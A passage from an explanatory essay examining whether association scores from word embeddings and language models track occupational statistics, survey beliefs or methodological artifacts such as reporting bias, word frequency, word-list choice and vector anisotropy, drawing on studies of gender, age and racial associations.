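| GloVe | Indirect | 0.61 | 0.51 |

The best direct scores therefore account for 37% to 49% of the variation in women's share across occupations. Rekabsaz and colleagues describe direct association as consistently better, but GloVe is an exception on the shorter list. Some of the gaps between methods are also small given how few occupations were tested. With 40 occupations, a correlation of 0.61 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.37 to 0.77, although comparing two methods on the same occupations is more precise than that interval suggests. The simple positive PMI counts did nearly as well as the embeddings.

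Rekabsaz and colleagues judged which method was best by assuming that Wikipedia mirrors the workforce, so the best method's close match with job statistics is not independent evidence for that assumption.

Another of their experiments shows that the scores can change while the US workforce stays the same. They copied every sentence in the corpus, swapped the gendered words in the copies, so that "she" became "he" and "uncle" became "aunt", and added the copies to the original. They then checked ten occupations that had scored as biased, five towards each gender. All ten moved into the range that they count as unbiased.

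### Age, where the stereotype and the census disagree

Age is a cleaner test than occupation because stereotypes about occupations are often roughly accurate. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) report that US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. Over the past decade, occupations with more women have not had younger workers either. If online text and images reflected the workforce, they would not link women with youth.

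Language models strongly associate men with older age. Guilbeault and colleagues measured the gender and age associations of 3,495 words and phrases for kinds of people, from occupations to general roles such as "neighbour", in GPT-2 Large. This is a language model (a program that learns to predict text) that OpenAI trained largely on web pages linked from Reddit. The more strongly a category was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87. They found the same pattern in eight other models, including word2vec and GloVe.

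The figure of 0.87 does not measure how many years younger women appear to be, and it covers many roles for which no census figures exist. Some of these roles, such as "chairman of the board" and "novice", imply an age by definition. However, the associations also predicted real age differences to some extent. A text-based measure can therefore contain some accurate information about age and still have a large slant that is absent from the workforce.

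Google Images results had the same slant, with women looking younger than men. The age gaps in the images correlated with those in official data at only 0.13. In sales, women were older than men in every year of the official figures but younger in the images. The correlation is low partly because official figures that combine age and gender cover only five broad industries, so the researchers had to compare images of 867 occupations with industry averages.

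Whether images count as a "distortion" also depends on what they are compared with. Among celebrities on IMDb, a film and television database, women were on average 6.5 years younger than men when photographed, based on their birth dates and the dates of the photographs. Those images misrepresent the age of working women in general, but they may accurately show whom the entertainment industry makes famous.

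Guilbeault and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to write tens of thousands of résumés for 54 occupations. In these résumés, applicants with women's names were on average 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less experience than applicants with men's names.

### Language models and labour statistics

Many recent studies count the people that language models describe, instead of measuring associations in the training text. An early example, *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023), found that the models' choices about gender and occupation were closer to people's beliefs than to US labour statistics.

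In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for the opening of a story about a character in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. They ranked the occupations by the percentage of male characters and compared each model's ranking with one based on US labour statistics and one based on stereotype ratings that psychologists published in 2003. All ten models' rankings were closer to the stereotype ratings. The gap was small for GPT-4o, whose rank correlation was 0.57 with the ratings and 0.54 with the labour statistics, and larger for Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 0.46 and 0.34. This agrees with Garg and colleagues' finding for news text, although Chen and colleagues did not hold either benchmark constant while testing the other.

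The average percentage of male characters was 14 to 29 points below men's share in the labour statistics, depending on the model, and even further below the stereotype ratings. GPT-2 XL, an older model, made 82% of its main characters men. Chen and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from post-training, when developers take a model that has already learned from a huge corpus and train it further to behave as they want.

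Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tested this with OLMo 3, whose developers have released its training data and a version of the model from each training stage. They asked each version for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating a gender, and compared the results with 2025 US labour statistics. Except in the most male-dominated occupations, the models wrote about women more often than the statistics would predict. This skew grew with each stage of post-training. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the original model's after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If the original model wrote about women half the time, the later versions would do so about 70%, 73% and 76% of the time.

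In a preliminary check, the original model already portrayed more workers as women than the statistics would predict in nearly all of the 84 occupations, so post-training is not the whole explanation. Some of the first increase may also come from a difference in prompts, because the original model could not follow instructions and had to continue a description instead. This difference does not affect the later increases.

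The text from the first stage of post-training does not explain the change either. It contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and it mostly associated the 15 occupations with men. Someone who counted co-occurrences in that text would have predicted a shift in the opposite direction. So it is unsafe to treat a modern model's output as a summary of the text it learned from.

In other comparisons with US labour statistics, the direction of the error varies. In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), four language models invented workers in 41 occupations. On average, they produced somewhat too many women and too few White and Black workers, but they produced too many men in jobs such as truck driver and electrician. Image generators show too few women. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), women are 82% of American social workers but only 22% of those in pictures from Stable Diffusion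 2.1. They are 48% of scientists but between 1% and 18% of those pictured, depending on the generator.

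## How closely do the scores match what people say they believe?

Garg and colleagues found that their scores matched crowdworkers' ratings of occupations more closely than they matched the workforce figures, but those ratings covered only gender. Other researchers have compared scores with opinions on many more subjects.

Scores can be compared with the opinions of three groups: the people who wrote the corpus, the people who read it, and survey respondents who may have done neither. If a score matches the writers' beliefs, it can stand in for a survey of them. If it matches what readers notice, the text conveys the association, whatever its writers think. A match with respondents shows that people outside the corpus hold the association too. Most studies use respondents because the people who wrote the text in a web crawl are unknown and can't be surveyed.

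### Surveys about kinds of people

Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, surveyed 247 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States about 57 identities, which are words for kinds of people, such as "judge", "toddler", "Republican" and "thug". Each worker rated four identities, so each average comes from about 15 people. The questions covered 17 dimensions: how good, powerful and active such people are; their age and gender; what percentage of them belong to each of five racial or ethnic groups; and how strongly they bring to mind each of seven institutions, such as medicine and politics.

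Joseph and Morgan scored the same identities from text using twelve public embedding models, several word lists for each dimension (such as "he" and "she" for gender) and several published formulas. They also used three earlier surveys, including one on the gender of 287 occupations. Across all the surveys and methods, the average correlation between scores and survey answers was 0.32. With a correlation of that size, the scores account for about 10% of the variation in the answers.

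That average includes some methods that work very badly. For example, using the survey's own labels to define gender lowered the correlation by about 0.5 compared with using "he" and "she". The choice of embedding model could lower it by as much as 0.35. No model was best overall, and nine of the twelve gave the highest correlation for at least one dimension.

How closely the scores matched people's stated beliefs depended most on the dimension. They matched best on institutions, and better on goodness and power than on activity. Among age, race and gender, they matched well only on gender.

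Newer models also produce moderate correlations. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) compared the word vectors inside large language models with ratings of 301 words from a survey of 1,750 Americans. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across 28 scales, such as kind to cruel. However, the words were general vocabulary, not names of groups.

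### Why gender does better than race

The scores match survey answers more closely on some dimensions than on others, mainly because the answers differ more between identities on those dimensions. Joseph and Morgan's respondents placed some identities near "always male" and others near "always female", but their average estimates of what percentage of people with each identity were Black differed much less. The two highest estimates were 47.3% for "criminal" and 42.4% for "thug". Across the dimensions, the spread of the average answers correlated at 0.91 with how closely the scores matched them.

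Spread has this effect even when a score is equally precise on every dimension. Suppose a score equals the average survey answer plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point scale. If the answers have a standard deviation of s, the correlation is

r = s / √(s² + 10²)

This gives 0.95 for a dimension like gender, where s is 30, and 0.45 for one like race, where s is 5. The survey has errors too. If individual answers vary by 20 points around the average, the average of 15 people's answers has a standard error of about 5. Even perfect scores would then correlate with the survey at only about 0.70 on the race dimension.

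The choice of words also favoured gender. Joseph and Morgan did not ask what percentage of Black people are Black, or whether a man is male, to avoid confusing people. But the gender comparison still included six family words, such as "mother" and "brother", that are male or female by definition. An embedding that places "mother" near "she" reflects the word's meaning, not a stereotype. Joseph and Morgan acknowledge that a list of heavily racialised identities with little connection to gender might reverse the result.

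An earlier study shows how much the list matters. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, asked 398 Americans on Mechanical Turk to rate 59 everyday items, from steak to opera, on scales of 0 to 100 for gender, race and class. They deliberately picked items that differ widely on these scales, and their first names included those most typical of Black and of White children born in California. The version published in 2019 gives these correlations between the ratings and the embeddings:

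| Text behind the embedding | Gender | Race | Class (rich or poor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Web crawl | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Google Books | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

For these items, the Google News scores matched the survey well on race. The preprint breaks the results down by topic, using only pairs of items that respondents had rated clearly differently. The embedding put every pair of first names, which had strong racial associations, in the same order as the survey. Clothing had weak racial associations, and the embedding matched the survey's order for 51.8% of those pairs, hardly better than the 50% expected by chance.

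Spread in the ratings cannot explain the differences between the rows of the table, because every row uses the same ratings. The low figure for books may come partly from the words used to define race. "Black" and "white" are also colours, and the Google Books text was all in lower case, so the program could not use capital letters to help tell the meanings apart.

Scales that run from one racial group to another may have a further problem. *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026) found that 180 everyday words that raters had judged racially neutral tended to lie closer to European names than to African ones in three embeddings. This shift would not change the correlation with a survey if it were the same for every word. But the study suggests that it may depend partly on how common a word is, in which case some identities could score as White just because people write about them often.

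### Extreme beliefs and the choice of method

A correlation describes a whole dimension, so Joseph and Morgan also tested single beliefs, such as the age people expect a boy to be. They took every identity that the survey placed clearly above or below "boy" in age and checked whether the embedding put each pair in the same order. On average, it ranked 74.9% of these pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. For the survey on the gender of occupations, the figure was 82.1%.

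The embedding matched people's stated beliefs almost perfectly when those beliefs were most extreme, but much less reliably when they were near the middle. On the scale for how Black an identity is, it ranked "thug" and "criminal" correctly against every other identity, but it did worse on "liberal".

Extreme averages also reflect shared beliefs, because an average can be near the end of a scale only if nearly everyone answers near that end. Writers are then likely to agree as well, so their texts will repeat the association consistently. When people disagree, their texts may contain contradictory associations, which an embedding blends together.

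However, this pattern arises partly because identities at the extremes have few close neighbours, which makes them easier to rank even if the embedding measures them no more precisely. If each identity's score has a random error of 10 points, an identity at 95 will almost never fall below one at 50, but an identity at 60 will do so about 24% of the time.

The figure of 74.9% is also too favourable, as Joseph and Morgan warn. For each dimension, they picked the combination of embedding, word list and formula that correlated best with the survey, then tested it on the same survey. A combination can come out best partly by luck. If twelve sets of random scores for 57 identities were compared with the survey, each would have an average correlation of zero, but the highest of the twelve correlations would average about 0.22. Real methods resemble one another, which reduces this effect, but Joseph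 and Morgan compared far more than twelve combinations, which increases it.

A fairer test would use half of the identities to choose the method and the other half to measure its accuracy. Researchers who study the 1920s usually can't do this because they have no survey to guide the choice. Their accuracy will probably be below 74.9%, although a sensible choice of words should do better than the methods whose correlations averaged 0.32.

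### Ten occupations in surveys, sentences and tweets

The match also depends on the type of text. *How Does Stereotype Content Differ across Data Sources?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2024) compared stereotypes of ten occupational groups, including nurses, politicians, farmers and bankers. Its benchmark was a survey by the psychologist Gandalf Nicolas and colleagues, in which about 57 people rated each group on sociability, morality, ability, assertiveness, status and how conservative its beliefs are. The survey asked how society views each group, so the answers describe stereotypes people know about, whether or not they share them.

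Fraser and colleagues compared these ratings with four kinds of text:

- adjectives that the same respondents had listed for each group
- sentences by crowdworkers whom other researchers had asked to write stereotypes
- sentences from ChatGPT about how North Americans see each group
- an average of 2,830 tweets per group from the United States and Canada, all of the form "nurses are" followed by an adjective

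They replaced the group's name with "these people" and used a language model, rather than co-occurrence counts, to place each sentence between opposites such as "honest" and "dishonest". The results therefore show whether the texts contain the stereotypes found in the survey, but not whether PMI or the WEAT would detect them.

For morality and status, the rank correlations with the survey were above 0.5 in every kind of text. With only ten groups, though, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the weaker results could be due to chance. For sociability, the correlation was 0.56 for ChatGPT's sentences and 0.43 for the crowdworkers', but negative for the tweets. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people tweeted that nurses were frustrated and tired, which lowered nurses' sociability score even though frustrated, tired people can still be friendly. Some people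 who called accountants fun were probably being sarcastic.

The same respondents rated farmers the least assertive of the ten groups but listed adjectives for them that the language model scored as the second most assertive. They had apparently taken "assertive" to mean pushy, while the model also scored "hard-working" and "strong" as assertive. So a low correlation can mean that the survey and the score use different definitions of a trait, rather than that the text misrepresents what people think.

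A survey can also miss stereotypes that text contains. Nicolas and colleagues' scales could not record the idea that scientists are male or the antisemitic stereotype that bankers are Jewish, but Fraser and colleagues found both in the sentences. But few of the texts mentioned whether a group was conservative, while the survey has an answer for every group because respondents were asked about it.

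### Do readers notice what the score detects?

Survey respondents usually haven't read the corpus, so their answers cannot show what it conveys to its readers. In *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?*, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested what German news conveys to its readers. An earlier study of 697,913 articles had scored how closely the names of ethnic and religious groups were associated with words for fear or admiration, using the same kind of single-word score that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had applied to occupations. Müller and colleagues chose Italians, whose coverage was balanced between the two emotions.

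The researchers wanted indirect associations, so they looked for pairs of sentences that shared a linking word. In one pair, an Italian politician blames the government for an "escalation" and a mayor fears an "escalation" of violence, but neither sentence calls Italians frightening. They collected 347 pairs each for fear, admiration and a control condition without words from the fear or admiration lists. The corpus had too few suitable fear sentences about Italians, so they took sentences about Spaniards and changed the nationality.

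To check that the score detected the difference, they removed every other mention of Italians from the corpus, inserted one set of sentences and trained a new embedding. They did this 100 times for each set. The median score pointed towards fear for the fear sentences and towards admiration for the admiration sentences. The median for the control sentences fell in between, closer to admiration.

They then randomly assigned 1,937 members of a German volunteer panel to read 50 sentences from one of the three sets. Afterwards, the readers rated how positively the sentences portrayed Italians and how much admiration and fear the sentences expressed. The set they read accounted for 20% of the variation in their ratings of positivity, 21% for admiration and 16% for fear.

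Müller and colleagues correctly predicted the results of eight of the nine comparisons they report. In the ninth, people who read the admiration sentences saw no less fear of Italians than people who read the control sentences. The score treats fear and admiration as opposite ends of one scale, but these readers did not see less fear when they saw more admiration.

This is good evidence that the score and human readers agree about the direction of an association, but weaker evidence that readers pick up indirect links. "Escalation" is alarming by itself, so readers might have reacted to the sentence about the Italian politician even without the one about the mayor. A group that read only the sentences about Italians would have helped settle this.

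The readers also saw a concentrated selection of sentences, which in a newspaper would be scattered among thousands of others. Because the experiment had only three conditions, it does not show how much a score must change before readers notice.

Müller and colleagues ask whose perceptions should count. Most of their readers (83.5%) had the Abitur, Germany's highest school-leaving qualification, and Italian immigrants might have read the same sentences differently. The readers were asked how the sentences portrayed Italians, so their answers do not show what the readers or the journalists themselves thought of Italians.

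### Writers and people who wrote none of the text

Testing whether text reveals its writers' views requires texts and questionnaire answers from the same people. In *Interpretable Semantic Gradients in SSD*, Plisiecki, Leniarska and colleagues (2026) collected 349 short posts about artificial intelligence from people who had also completed questionnaires on two forms of narcissism. The embeddings of the posts correlated with the writers' answers about seeking admiration, at about 0.47, but had no reliable relationship with their answers about rivalry, which involves hostility towards others. The study measured personality traits, not stereotypes, but it shows that text can reveal some traits of its writers much better than others.

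Agreement between the scores and people who did not write the corpus is evidence against the strong version of the author-perception argument, which holds that a score provides no information about society. The Google News scores correlate at 0.88 with how 398 Mechanical Turk workers rated the masculinity of steak and other everyday items. There would be no reason for this correlation if the scores reflected only an outlook peculiar to journalists. The obvious explanation is that writers and respondents share many associations, which is a fact about a society, although not about how it treats people. The evidence is much weaker for dimensions such as activity, on which scores and surveys agree less.

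The match between the scores and survey answers does not settle what the scores measure, because respondents may have learned some of their associations from the same kinds of text that researchers score. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) adapted language models to online news, television or radio. The models' output predicted Americans' survey answers about COVID-19 and consumer confidence, and predicted them better for people who followed the media closely. This does not prove that the media shaped their answers, since people also choose media they already agree with. The finding may also apply less to beliefs about nurses, because people have more chance to form their own impression of nurses than of a new virus.

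If journalists invented an association and their readers adopted it, a survey would match the score even if the association had no basis in fact. The match would not show where the association came from, but it would still be evidence against the claim that the score shows only the journalists' perceptions, because readers would hold the association too.

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans found that both their respondents and the Google News embedding placed techno music towards the White end of the scale, although music historians trace techno partly to African American artists in Detroit in the 1980s. Two groups can reach the same true belief separately by observing the same facts, but a shared mistake is more likely to have spread from one group to the other or to have reached both from a third source. The placement may not be a mistake, though, if people were thinking of techno's present audience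 rather than its origins.

Respondents may also agree with writers because the two groups have similar backgrounds. Joseph and Morgan did not record the age, race or education of their 247 respondents, because they assumed that people from the same national culture would give much the same answers. If that assumption is wrong, the survey may match the text only because its respondents resemble the writers.

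## What besides facts and attitudes can produce an association score?

Association scores only partly match official statistics and surveys. Errors in the surveys explain some of the mismatch. Much of the rest could come from what people consider worth mentioning, or from the method used to calculate the scores.

### What people leave out

Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, looked for it in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. Phrases such as "my eyes" appeared 18.5 million times and phrases such as "my spleen" appeared 47,000 times, although nearly everyone has both. "Murdered" was almost four times as common as "breathed". People wrote "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time", and "won the race" six times as often as "lost the race",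 though most races have at least as many losers as winners.

Crashes show the size of the gap, because the United States publishes figures for them.

| | Crashes in the US, 2006 | Mentions in the web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The last column is rough because the web text also covers crashes from other years and countries. Even so, someone who judged danger by word counts would think planes are more dangerous than motorcycles.

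Gordon and Van Durme's explanation draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers try to be as informative as necessary and no more. People leave out what their readers already know and write more about what interests them. Rarity alone does not predict what they mention. They often mention brown hair even though it is common, and seldom mention a scratch on someone's arm, which is less common but trivial.

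PMI partly corrects for reporting bias because it accounts for how common each word is. "Spleen" is rare everywhere, so its PMI with "my" could be as high as that of "eyes". But PMI does not correct for people's tendency to state the same fact more readily about one group than another, which is the kind of reporting bias that matters most for stereotypes.

A larger corpus does not help if everyone leaves out the same things. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied the picture captions that vision-language models learn from. People rarely mention in a caption how many objects a picture contains or which one is on the left. In LAION, a collection of captioned web images, about 0.1% of captions describe where things are in relation to each other, while 3.2% contain the word "black". The open models they tested scored on average 54 points lower than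 people on questions about position, number, time and negation. More data, larger models and captions translated from other languages did not solve the problem.

Captions of the same pictures described number and position two to three times as often under instructions from two newer datasets as under the original instructions. What a text leaves out can therefore depend on the task as well as on what there was to see.

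### Marked phrases

Gordon and Van Durme point out that people say "a man with one leg" and "a blue pencil" but hardly ever "a man with two legs" or "a yellow pencil". If writers likewise mention a nurse's sex mainly when the nurse is a man, "nurse" can appear more often with male words than with female ones, even though most nurses are women.

Take an invented town with 900 female and 100 male nurses, and one article about each. Writers state the nurse's sex, as in "female nurse" or "male nurse", for 2% of the women and 40% of the men. That gives 18 mentions of "female nurse" and 40 of "male nurse". The ratio in the text is the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two reporting rates:

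(900 / 100) × (2% / 40%) = 9 × 0.05 = 0.45

In base-2 logarithms, the units of PMI, this is 3.17 − 4.32 = −1.15. If "female" and "male" are equally common in the corpus as a whole, −1.15 is also the gap between their PMIs with "nurse", and nursing scores as a male job. The score combines the sex ratio among nurses with how often writers state the sex of male and female nurses, and we can't separate the two using the text alone. A town where 31% of nurses were women, and where writers stated everyone's sex equally often, would have the same score.

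The count reverses the facts even though the writers hold the usual stereotype. They mention that a nurse is a man because they expect a woman, or think their readers do. Anyone who took the score as a direct measure of the writers' beliefs would get those beliefs backwards too.

The score here depends heavily on the word list, because English pronouns are harder to leave out than adjectives. Suppose each article also refers to its nurse once as "she" or "he". Then 90% of the pronouns would be female, compared with 31% of the adjectives and 87% of the two combined.

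It is less clear whether writers really treat jobs this way. Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024), in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, looked for the pattern in two large corpora. People are more likely to mention a banana's colour when it is blue than when it is yellow, so by analogy they should mention gender more often for female carpenters and male nurses than for male carpenters and female nurses. Ju and colleagues did not find strong evidence of this. Instead, the more female an occupation was, the more writers mentioned gender, perhaps because people see such jobs as more gendered. The rates of 2% and 40% therefore illustrate the possible effect of selective mention and are not estimates of what writers typically do.

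### "People" and "men"

Women and men are each about half of humanity, so words such as "person" and "someone" have no obvious reason to be closer to words for one sex. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, tested whether they are, using embeddings from a web crawl of more than 630 billion words. They compared 30 words for people with 38 words for women and 36 for men. The words for people were closer to the words for men, by 0.017 in average cosine similarity. The effect size was 0.465, which psychologists would call medium. It is well below the 1.24 that Bailey and colleagues cite for the stereotype linking men with science and women with the arts.

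They also scored 538 words for personality traits, including 145 that all three of their raters considered more typical of one sex. Among those 145, words for women were closer to traits considered typical of women, such as "sympathetic", than to traits considered typical of men, such as "grumpy", by a gap of 0.016. Words for men were about equally close to both, with a gap of only 0.003, which is not significant. The WEAT hides this asymmetry because it subtracts one sex's gap from the other's. A WEAT on these traits would seem to show a stereotype about both sexes when nearly all of it came from the words for women.

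Writers' habits about when to mention a person's sex could produce this pattern. If they treat a man as an ordinary person and mention sex mainly when writing about a woman, words for men will appear in all sorts of contexts, and words for women in fewer and more stereotyped ones. A belief that men are the typical humans could also produce the pattern, and the scores do not distinguish between the two explanations.

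Bailey and colleagues repeated the analysis without words such as "he" and "man", which English speakers sometimes use for people of either sex, and the result held. But dropping "he" from a word list does not remove it from the corpus. A sentence such as "a good doctor listens to his patients" still affects the vectors for "doctor" and "his", and it indirectly affects the vectors for other male words with similar neighbours. Bailey and colleagues accept that the use of male words for people of either sex may have helped to create the bias.

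### Word frequency

Other influences enter when a program turns the text into numbers. Word frequency is one of the best documented. Calculating a cosine involves dividing by the lengths of the two vectors, and in common embeddings a vector's length depends partly on how common the word is. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) analyzed how this affects the WEAT in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*.

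Suppose "door" has the same PMI with "she" as with "he", so that its vector has the same dot product with both of their vectors, say 2. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors. If the vector for "door" has length 4, the one for "she" length 4 and the one for "he", a more common word, length 5, the cosines are 2 / (4 × 4) = 0.125 and 2 / (4 × 5) = 0.100. "Door" comes out closer to "she", although the text links it equally with both. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, for a word like this, the WEAT finds no difference only if the two attribute words are equally common. Their proof assumes that the embedding reproduces the PMI table exactly, which real embeddings do not.

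In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) trained embeddings on the 2021 English Wikipedia with its words in random order, which preserves each word's frequency but destroys every real association. Common words were especially similar to one another in these embeddings, though every pair of words would have been about equally similar on average if embeddings recorded only associations. This dependence on frequency appeared with skip-gram, GloVe and the related program fastText, in all 78 combinations of settings.

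They then returned to the unscrambled text, in which "he" is about three times as common as "she", and deleted random sentences containing "he" until it was about 300 times rarer. Random deletion should leave "he" with much the same mix of neighbouring words, so a good measure of association would barely change. With GloVe, "war" and "battle" then scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" as more male than "wrestler". Few real corpora are that lopsided. With skip-gram, the deletions mainly affected the scores of common words. Scores for ethnicity and wealth were also sensitive to word frequency.

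According to *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023), skip-gram and GloVe scores both tend to make common words look male, while a score based on PMI, which is calculated directly from co-occurrence counts, tilts slightly male but does not clearly depend on frequency. The frequency effect could matter for Bailey and colleagues' result, because "people" and "someone" are very common words. They found that their words for men were not significantly more common than their words for women, which makes frequency a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because word frequencies vary so widely that a comparison of 36 words with 38 could miss a sizeable difference.

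An embedding can also exaggerate an association that is in the text. Ethayarajh and colleagues devised a score and calculated it from both Wikipedia's co-occurrence counts and a skip-gram embedding of the same text. Negative scores indicate a female association, and the score for "nurse" went from −0.190 in the counts to −1.047 in the embedding. Across 68 gender-stereotyped words, the average strength of the association rose from 0.253 to 0.450, while the average for 200 randomly chosen neutral words hardly changed. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the increase to indirect co-occurrence.

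### Tweets, names and racial attitudes

A distortion of this kind can be mistaken for a finding about society. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the WEAT could detect regional differences in racial attitudes. The researchers sorted 1.12 billion tweets from 2010 to 2014 into 214 US metropolitan areas, leaving out retweets. Many areas had too few tweets for a good embedding of their own, so the researchers trained one embedding on a mixture from all the areas, then continued training it separately on 500,000 tweets from each. They did this five times and averaged the results.

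Each area's WEAT score came from Caliskan and colleagues' lists of names and of pleasant and unpleasant words, with a higher score meaning a more anti-Black association. The researchers compared the scores with five other measures:

- the area's average result on an IAT about race
- how much more warmly respondents said they felt towards White than Black Americans
- a survey scale of racial resentment
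- White respondents' opposition to affirmative action
- residential segregation between Black and White people

The table gives the relationship between the WEAT score and each measure, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Held constant | IAT | Warmer feelings towards White people | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
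| Nothing | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Standard controls | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Black share of population | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

All five relationships were significant, even after controlling for poverty, education, population, rural households and region. However, three were in the opposite direction from what was expected. For example, areas with more racial resentment had scores that were less anti-Black.

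Van Loon and colleagues offer name frequency as an explanation. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to put words of similar frequency near each other, so rare words end up closer to unpleasant ones. Twitter users write distinctively Black names less often where few Black Americans live, so the names score as more unpleasant there, regardless of what people say about those who have them. When the researchers controlled for the share of name mentions that were distinctively Black, none of the five relationships was significant.

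This also helps explain the signs. The IAT figure is an average across everyone in an area who took the test, presumably including Black residents, who are less likely to favour White faces. An area with few Black residents could therefore have higher average IAT and WEAT scores even if its White residents were no more prejudiced than those elsewhere.

A result that is no longer significant could still be real. With only 214 areas, the study could miss a modest relationship. The figure for segregation is also the same in the last row as with the standard controls. But the study gives no good reason to treat the WEAT scores as a measure of regional attitudes, and the standard controls did not reveal the problem, which is also worrying.

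### Word lists and chance

An association score can also depend on which words researchers choose to stand for a group or a trait. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers. One list for women starts with "woman" and "she", another with "lady", "nun" and "heroine", and a third includes "baker", "nanny" and "socialite". Antoniak and Mimno measured how close six lists for women were to unpleasant words in embeddings of online book reviews. The lists gave consistent results for romances but widely varying results for history and biography, so a researcher's conclusion about which genre portrays women more negatively could depend on the list.

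The words chosen for a list can partly determine the score. One list for unpleasantness contains "jail" and "poverty". If a group is poorer or more often in prison, accurate reports of this will move its names closer to the list, whatever the writers think of the group. A list for domestic work contains "mom", which ties the list to women because the word itself is female.

The choice of attribute words can reverse an association. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that "door" was more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both results had an effect size of 2, the maximum, and a p-value of 0. But a test that compares one word with one other word always gives an effect size of 2 or −2, and its p-value can only be 0 or 0.5 because there are only two ways to split two words into two groups.

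Real tests use longer lists, though often not much longer ones. The WEAT for careers and families has eight names for each sex. Suppose male and female names had the same average association, and individual names varied randomly around it. With eight names on each side, about one test in eight would still give a large effect size (above 0.8) in one direction or the other. With 25 on each side, fewer than one in a hundred would. This uncertainty comes from the choice of names, so a larger corpus would not remove it.

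Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, put the risk much higher. They simulated 10,000 tests with eight words in each list and no real bias, and report that about 38% had an effect size at least as extreme as their example of 1.27. But under the set-up they describe, the proportion should be below 1%.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's analysis of real embeddings is more informative. They modelled individual cosines instead of averages and added control words unrelated to the stereotypes. For "Muslim", the closest words tended to come from the stereotype about Muslims, but words from stereotypes about other religions were also closer than the neutral controls. For "priest", the closest words were ordinary human attributes. With word lists as short as those commonly used, they usually found no strong reason to infer a systematic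 bias.

### The geometry of embeddings

Cosines work best when vectors spread out evenly in all directions, which they don't in many language models. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) found in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* that pairs of randomly chosen vectors from GPT-2 had an average cosine of 0.997. Because almost all the vectors are this similar, the WEAT depends on tiny differences between cosines. Their correction, whitening, rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction.

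When ten standard WEATs were run on seven models before and after whitening, 12 of the 70 results lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. Before whitening, GPT-2 placed weapons closer than musical instruments to pleasant words, with an effect size of −0.87. After whitening, musical instruments were closer, as expected, with an effect size of 1.05.

Eight of the 12 results that lost significance came from the three tests that compare European American and African American names. In one of these, the effect size for GloVe fell from 0.95 to 0.24. The effect size for the association of male names with careers and female names with family fell much less. For word2vec, it fell only from 1.89 to 1.81.

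The corrected scores may not be the right ones. There is good reason to prefer them for GPT-2, because whitening raised the correlation between the model's cosine similarities and people's ratings of word similarity from 0.263 to 0.620. For word2vec, the same correlation fell slightly, from 0.686 to 0.661, so the three results that lost significance in that model are harder to interpret. Some changes in significance may also reflect small shifts around the threshold. Still, Ono et al. and van Loon et al. give separate reasons to be more cautious about scores for race than about the best-supported scores for gender.

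### Which causes come from the writers?

The author-perception argument can allow for habits of mention. Writers decide from their own standpoint whether a nurse's sex is worth stating, as the argument's second premise holds. But these decisions make it harder to infer the writers' view from the score. In the invented town, the high count for "male nurse" comes from the writers' assumption that nurses are women, so a critic would have to know about that assumption before interpreting the number.

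Readers can often infer what usually happens from a sentence about an exception. Gordon and Van Durme's example, "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt", implies that people in crashes often are hurt. Counting how often "crashed" appears near "hurt" leaves out the meaning of "but" and "wasn't". What writers mention, and how, is also not entirely up to them, because it depends on what readers already know, on the task and on conventions such as using "he" for anyone.

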